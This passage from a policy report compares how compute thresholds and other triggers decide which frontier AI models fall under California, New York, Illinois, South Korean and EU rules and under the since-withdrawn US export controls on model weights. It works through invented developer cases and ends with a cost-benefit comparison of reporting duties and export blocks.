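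Supporters added the cost condition to answer the criticism that a fixed compute number would reach more and more companies as chips became cheaper. It does that, but it works badly in a stall. Under the same price assumptions, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $140 million at the start, so the bill would have covered the model. A year later, the same run would have cost about $94 million and fallen outside the bill. After two years, a run would have needed about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. If developers had kept their runs the same size, the bill would gradually have stopped covering new models, even though better methods were making them more capable.

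The bill's duties were heavier than those in SB 53. A developer would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The attorney general could have sued for damages if the developer failed to do so and serious harm followed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

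Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue condition narrows the group further, so it misses the small, dangerous models behind Newsom's first objection, just as SB 1047 would have. Poorly targeted criteria do less harm, though, when they only require companies to publish and report.

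### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by decree. The decree sets the level at 10^26 FLOP, and the duties apply only if the system also meets science ministry criteria on how advanced the technology is and how seriously its risks could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

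The Korean design combines compute with a judgement about the model itself, whereas the American states combine it with the developer's revenue. A system has to meet all the Korean conditions, so the ministry's criteria can exclude systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but can't bring in one trained with less, such as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even if an official thinks it is dangerous.

### Whether federal law would override the states

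No federal statute overrides the state laws, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, contends that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

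The White House has had more success stopping bills before they pass. Utah's HB 286 combined the same 10^26 and $500 million conditions and cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

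The federal bill most relevant to the state thresholds is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier discussion draft by the two would have blocked state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

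Trahan has since proposed the opposite approach. Under a summary she released on 19 November, federal law would be a floor, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The full text was not yet public when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the change.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to fix a state threshold. Under the July wording, a state that lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 might impose a new obligation on the newly covered developers, which federal law would forbid. Under a floor, the lower threshold would presumably count as more protective and be allowed. Someone would still have to compare laws that are stricter in different respects. For example, a state law with a higher compute threshold but yearly audits would be stricter for some developers and laxer for others.

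The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of their AI legislation as still unclear. Preemption also remains disputed. At a Washington panel in December, Fiefia argued that three years without new state rules is "a lifetime in AI", while a technology trade group asked for one national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

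SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. All three state laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent. Illinois extends this to its other duties, but only if the federal rules require a comparable outside audit.

### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU treats compute as a presumption and gives the Commission a way to correct it in both directions. A model poses systemic risk under the AI Act if:

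(its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has not accepted a rebuttal) or the Commission has designated it

A provider seeking a rebuttal must show that its model, although above 10^25 FLOP, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Act's test is whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, so evaluation results are the obvious evidence. A company whose training run went badly could use them to show that its model was well behind the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider's duties continue.

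Rebuttal should become more useful as methods improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may have been among the best when it was released in 2024 and well behind two years later. Its provider would then have a reasonable case for rebuttal, and the Commission could lift the heavier duties from that provider without changing the threshold for anyone else. But each case takes staff time, and the Commission has to check that the provider's tests brought out the model's full abilities.

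Designation works the other way. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, that a model below 10^25 has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy;
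- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test suits a model sold through an online service, but it is much less useful for an open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own machines without registering with the developer.

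Of the American and EU rules, designation by the Commission comes closest to fixing the problem that a pretraining stall creates for compute thresholds. The criteria let the Commission consider a model's evaluations and tools, so it could designate a model whose gains came from distillation or a small amount of RL. R1 would have been an obvious candidate if the Commission had held this power in January 2025.

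By early December 2026, however, the Commission did not appear to have designated any model below the threshold, and it had ranked the designation criteria among its lower priorities for the year. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually become public. For now, nobody knows how strong the evidence for a designation would have to be.

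Designation is also limited in practice because the Commission has to find the model first, and providers below 10^25 FLOP don't notify it. The Commission also needs evidence about an existing model, so it will usually act after release, when the weights of an open model may already be on thousands of computers. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider no sooner than six months after designation, and only for new reasons. Six months is a long time for a small firm that thinks the Commission was wrong, which is one reason for the Commission to explain in advance what results would lead it to designate a model.

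### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI law should apply to a company based on characteristics of the company itself rather than the properties of its models. For example, the law could cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development or on compute. Its duties would then apply to the company's activities as a whole.

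Their first example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming. They think it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. They accept that any legal trigger has to use some proxy for danger, but think training compute is becoming a steadily worse one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think training compute will become harder to calculate. If a run fails halfway and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, the developer has to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, its training compute might come to include all the compute used to run it. A developer might also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a smaller model below the threshold. They ask whether the smaller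 model should count as covered, and what should happen if human researchers did half the design work. States could answer these questions differently, and a company would have a reason to prefer whichever answers kept its total down.

A law could instead refer to dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that is premature, because researchers disagree about how to measure it and what would count as alarming. A law triggered by such behaviour would also apply too late if its main purpose is to help the government learn about risks before they are obvious.

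A company-based law could cover dangers that aren't tied to any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and employees' sabotage of internal safety systems. They compare their approach with American financial regulation, where risky products change quickly but the firms are easy to identify. They estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

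Spending would have been a steadier measure than training-run size during the recent pretraining stall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent far more on research compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A company-based trigger would have covered OpenAI throughout, however it divided its compute between pretraining, RL and experiments.

The most serious objection is that such a law would miss small firms with capable models. Caputo points out that regulators used to be able to find the companies at the frontier by tracking the scarce chips and energy they needed. If a plateau lets many firms catch up, a spending threshold will miss them for the same reason that a compute threshold does. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that new capabilities will still usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, and that they don't want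 to rely only on company-based rules. This reply answers the objection for unfamiliar risks, but not for a known danger that a cheaper model can soon reproduce.

A spending limit could also catch companies that pose little frontier risk, such as a carmaker with a large budget for self-driving software. The drafter can count only spending on general-purpose models, but then has to define what that includes. A company that trains one model for both advertising and chat would have to divide its costs, and it could pay a partner to do some of the work. The drafter therefore has to define which costs count instead of which computing operations count. Accountants have long experience of allocating costs, though, and outside auditors already check the results at many companies.

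*Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown's CSET, gives the familiar reasons for using compute: it tracks capability, is fairly easy to measure and spares small developers. But the paper claims a strong correlation between compute and capability only for a given type of model, and reasoning models are arguably a different type from ordinary ones.

SB 53 includes three criteria that are useful for comparing these proposals. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Revenue does well on all three for a listed company, which publishes its accounts, but less well for a private one. Spending on AI research is harder to check from outside, because even listed companies rarely report it separately.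 A company can know its compute in advance, but outsiders would find it hard to verify. Designation gives companies the least advance notice, although a published decision is easy to check.

Company-based duties could also come from an industry body. A Lawfare article describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise the organisation, and companies could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect that either the industry will capture such a body or the body's rules will stifle the industry. The article argues that careful design of the body's governance and the agency's powers can limit both problems. An industry body would make the rules faster to update, but someone would still have to define which companies count as frontier developers.

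### A covered developer and a covered release

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties concern only its models above that threshold, which the law calls frontier models. Its safety framework applies to those models, and it must publish a transparency report only when it releases one of them or a substantially modified version.

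Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. In 2027 it uses better methods to train a more capable model from scratch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company is still a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, but the new model isn't a frontier model. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it, and has to report safety incidents only if they involve the older model, though California encourages reports about other foundation models.

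The whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. An employee who warns the authorities about a model below the threshold has the same protection as one who warns about a model above it. California officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model below the threshold from a covered company's staff before they hear from the company.

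If the company had put the 2025 model through another round of RL instead, its training compute would still be above 10^26 operations. The duty to publish would then depend on whether the new version was "substantially modified". Under the law, each large developer decides this for itself and explains how in its framework, so two companies could treat similar updates differently.

The distinction also matters when two companies contribute to one model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a firm which only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer. A firm that changes the weights does more than that. Suppose one company trains an open-weight base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and another uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it. The total includes the original run, so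 the modified model reaches 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and seems to be a frontier model.

It is less clear that the model has a frontier developer. California and New York require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the specification, and neither company used 10^26 operations on its own. A regulator could answer that the specification includes the original run, so the second company takes on the whole total when it trains the model further. Illinois's wording fits this reading slightly better, but none of the three laws settles the question. Under the EU's one-third test, the second company would clearly be a provider, because the compute it added is 71 percent of the compute used in the original run.

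### Three cases

The differences between these triggers are easiest to see with invented developers whose models resemble recent ones.

- **The large laboratory** has $10 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion a year on AI research and compute. It trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the past and now releases a stronger one that took 6 × 10^25.
- **The small firm** has $40 million in revenue and spends $30 million a year. Its efficient reasoning model took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as R1.
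- **The modifier** has $1 billion in revenue and spends $400 million a year. It took an open-weight base trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and added 3.4 × 10^25 in post-training, for a total of 4 × 10^25.

The table uses a spending limit of $1 billion a year for the company-based test. That figure is only an illustration.

| Test | Large laboratory | Small firm | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25, or designation | Release covered | Not covered unless the Commission designates the model | Release covered |
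| California, New York and Illinois | Developer covered, release not | Neither covered | Neither covered |
| SB 1047: 10^26 and $100 million | Release not covered | Release not covered | Release not covered |
| South Korea: 10^26 and further criteria | Release not covered | Release not covered | Release not covered |
| FRONTIER Act: 10^26 | Developer covered | Developer not covered | Developer not covered |
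| Company spending above $1 billion | Developer and all its activities covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the American or Korean compute tests clearly covers any of the three new models, although all three could be close to the frontier. Each model fails the compute condition, so removing the revenue condition would change nothing, even for the small firm. The laboratory and the modifier already have revenue well above $500 million.

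If the laboratory had never trained a model above 10^26 operations, the state laws would not cover it, despite its $10 billion in revenue. The EU's rules cover its new model either way, because their threshold is ten times lower.

The tests disagree most about the modifier. It becomes a provider with the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but has none in California, although its post-training alone took more than three times the compute at which the EU's duties begin. SB 1047 would not have covered it either, because the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the modifier exceeds, applied only to models built on a covered base. The company-based test doesn't cover it because heavy post-training isn't yet very expensive. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $24 million in chip time. A spending threshold of $300 million would cover the modifier, but probably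 also many companies with less capable models.

A state could fix the first case with a short amendment extending a large frontier developer's duties to any foundation model that the developer knows, or should know from its own evaluations, to be at least as capable as one of its frontier models. The developer already tests its new models, so it would have the evidence before release. To cover the modifier, the state would need a lower compute threshold and a clear statement that the compute already used to train a model counts toward the total of whoever trains it further.

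Neither change would reach the small firm. A compute threshold low enough to cover its model would also cover many ordinary models, and its revenue and spending wouldn't set it apart from other firms. The state would have to let an agency designate individual models after testing them, as the EU does, and give the agency enough staff to look for such models. To protect small firms, the state could at first require only security for the weights and an outside evaluation, and add other duties only if the evaluators found a dangerous capability.

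## Using a compute number to control exports of model weights

The compute triggers in state and EU law make companies report, publish or test. In January 2025 the United States used a compute number more strictly, to limit which models companies could send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

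BIS considered a model's weights (its trained parameters) the valuable part because developers often publish the design and supporting code, and rivals can work out any unpublished parts more easily than they can train new weights. A thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere immediately, which is not possible with a stolen chip.

American officials were mainly worried about four uses: military and intelligence work, helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The rule therefore restricted the chips needed to train an advanced model and the weights of a finished one. It did not restrict access through an API, which lets customers send requests over the internet to a model on someone else's machines.

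BIS chose the number of training operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS expected leading developers to keep making their training runs several times larger each year, so a high threshold would cover only frontier models. In January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the test.

### How the control worked

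BIS added an entry called 4E091 to its list of controlled items. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out the entry's conditions, which a company could check in this order:

1. If the developer had published the weights, the control did not apply, however large the model was.
2. If training had taken 10^26 operations or fewer, the control did not apply. The total included later training, such as fine-tuning.
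3. If the developer had started from published weights, the control did not apply unless the added training exceeded 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.
4. If the model had taken fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model, the control did not apply.

The last condition let the threshold rise as open-weight models improved, since withholding weights serves little purpose when anyone can download better ones. Under the legal text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), capability is measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported freely. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm the classification.

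The exemption for published weights followed BIS's usual practice, but it meant that BIS might refuse to let a company send the weights of a closed model above the threshold to one customer in Poland, even though the company could legally publish them for the whole world. The control worked only as long as leading developers had commercial reasons to keep their weights secret.

Exporters needed a licence to send a controlled model to any destination, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

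| Who would receive the weights | Rule |
|---|---|
| A company from the United States or a partner, storing them outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China | No licence needed if the storage site met the security conditions |
| The same company, storing them in Macau or an embargoed country | Licence needed |
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent anywhere else | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it |

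The last row covered Poland and Austria as well as China, since neither EU country was on the list of partners.

The security conditions show how hard weights are to contain. The storage site had to keep them on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection fast enough to carry the whole file out in six months or less had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For one terabyte of weights, the requirement covered any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slow even for a home internet line.

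BIS also claimed authority over some models not made by American companies. If a developer abroad trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to American export controls, it needed permission to send the weights anywhere. The requirement also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model.

### The rule's withdrawal and what replaced it

No company ever had to comply with the weight controls, which were due to apply from 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

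The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the licence exception for partner countries. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take with a rule that was formally in force but not enforced.

BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the change deleted the 4E091 entry, the claim over foreign-made weights and the exception for partners. By early December, no published American rule appeared to control model weights by training compute, or to list them as a controlled item at all.

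The government can still restrict a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before it made its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available to any foreign person. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and that access to Fable returned on 1 July with added safeguards. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July. Because the letter named models instead of setting a compute number, it applied to them however efficiently they had been trained. But it went further than the diffusion rule by cutting off access to the models as well as their weights, and other developers had no public criteria for what might lead to a similar letter.

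The November rule controls computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it rents out more than a set amount of capacity to companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. This is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. At half their peak speed, those chips would need about ten months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years for one of 10^26.

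According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the control can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Its legal basis is less settled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

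### Three models under the diffusion rule

If the weight controls had stayed in place, they would have classified recent models as follows. The compute figures and scores on Epoch's capability index are the estimates used earlier, and Composer's total is calculated from the share Cursor stated.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Controlled, at least at first |
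| GPT-5, closed, with strong RL gains | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Not controlled |
| Composer 2.5, further training of an open-weight model | 3.9 × 10^25 | None | Not controlled |

xAI would have needed permission to send Grok 4's weights to a Polish company, while OpenAI could have sent GPT-5's without asking. Their scores were close enough to count as a tie, which is a poor result for a rule meant to hold back the most capable models. OpenAI would have had to increase GPT-5's training compute by half to bring it under control.

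Grok 4 also shows a problem with the adjustment for open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched it in January 2026, so an adjustment based on the best published model should have exempted Grok 4's weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as exempting closed models weaker than the best open ones, even above 10^26 operations. But the legal text compares numbers of operations, and K2.5 took only about 5.8 × 10^24. If that is the number needed to match K2.5, the adjustment exempts nothing above 10^26, and Grok 4 stays under control even though anyone can download a roughly equal model. The adjustment could exempt Grok 4 only if BIS assumed older, less efficient methods that would need close to Grok 4's own total to match K2.5. Like the main threshold, the adjustment assumed that more capable models need more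 compute.

Composer 2.5 would have fallen outside the control simply because its total training compute was below 10^26 FLOP. Cursor added about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to K2.5, more than three times the 10^25 allowance for further training, but that allowance was irrelevant to a model below 10^26.

The allowance would matter if the base model were larger. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and another firm spends 10^25 FLOP on RL to turn it into a much better reasoning model, which it keeps closed. The second firm could export the new model freely. The RL that transformed DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP on the higher estimate, and the allowance is roughly 80 times that. BIS could have replied that anyone with the published base model could do the same, but that is true only if the training method and data are also public.

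A similar allowance applied to data centres that BIS had approved in advance. They could fine-tune a controlled model outside the partner countries using up to 25 percent as many operations as its original training took. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25, five times the EU's threshold for a whole model.

### Whether weights matter less when inference matters more

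Heavier inference makes stolen weights worth less, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for all the inference. Ord illustrates this with a case in which training compute stops growing at about GPT-5's level while the inference used at deployment grows a hundredfold.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $500 million on training a model and $500 million on running it for a year. Someone who steals the weights and offers the same service avoids the training cost, which is half the total. If every task takes 100 times as much inference, running the service for a year costs $50 billion, and stealing the weights saves about 1 percent of the total.

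This argument is good for commercial theft but weaker for a buyer or thief who could not have trained the model at any price. A government that lacks the chips for a large training run gains a capability it could not otherwise have, even if each use is expensive, and its costs fall as inference gets cheaper. It can also remove the model's safeguards and hide its queries from the developer, both of which would be hard through an API.

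Ord's exception for people who want only a few very good answers also applies to stolen weights. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average, so a thousand attempts would cost only about $10,000.

Heavier use of inference weakens BIS's case for controlling weights to prevent mass surveillance much more than its case for controlling them to prevent weapons development. Watching millions of people requires a model to process huge amounts of material every day, so a government that stole the weights would still need a lot of computing power. But designing a weapon or finding a way into one important network may take only a few successful answers.

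The exception also weakens the case for BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations, because many of the weights that matter for this kind of misuse fall below it, and the rule would have let a company send those anywhere.

Controlling computing power, as BIS now does, fits Ord's main argument better than controlling weights, because a foreign company needs chips for inference as well as training. But it does little about his exception. The hypothetical model from the earlier EU calculation uses about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per 50-million-token attempt. The 760 chips allowed under the November limit, running at a tenth of their peak speed, could together complete about 1,600 such attempts a day.

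Ord also expects chip export controls to work less well for inference, because many smaller data centres can supply it. The November rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres that operate as a single pool, which makes it harder to split a large training run between sites to avoid the limit. Separate inference tasks don't need linked sites, so a customer could apparently rent capacity just below the limit at several unconnected ones and give each different tasks.

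### Blocking a transfer and requiring a report

In 2024 BIS proposed a rule, published on GovInfo, to carry out the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order. If a reporting rule like this covers a harmless model, the developer has to file paperwork, whereas an export control on the same model may lose the developer a foreign customer and deprive that customer of a product it has built a business on.

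A simple test is to impose a duty when p × H > C, where p is the chance that the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, H is the harm the duty would prevent if it were, and C is the cost of imposing the duty. To take invented figures, if a report costs $100,000 to prepare and would prevent $100 million of harm, it is worth requiring when p is above 0.1 percent. If blocking an export costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, p has to be above 5 percent. This is why a government can require reports when the evidence of danger is weak, but should want much better evidence before it blocks an export.

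Missing a dangerous model also does more harm under an export control than under a reporting rule. A government that fails to require a report can ask for one later, but it cannot recall weights that have left the country. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but block more harmless ones, and raising it would do the reverse, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better measure than compute.

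Test results are a better measure for export controls than training compute. Nobody can export weights until at least part of the training is done, so an export authority can ask for test results before it decides and doesn't need a figure that is known in advance. It could require a report on any closed model above, say, 10^25 FLOP, and base the licence decision on what the model can do with a large inference budget and how its abilities compare with those of published models. This approach would have treated GPT-5 and Grok 4 alike, and lifted the controls on both once an open-weight model had matched their abilities.

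Testing would take longer than looking up a number, and a company planning a data centre abroad would not know whether it could store its newest model there. The diffusion rule reduced this uncertainty by letting companies from partner countries receive weights without a licence if they kept the weights secure. An authority that relied on tests could keep that exception, so that most mistakes would lead to extra security instead of a lost sale. It would still need a compute threshold or some other trigger to decide which models to test.
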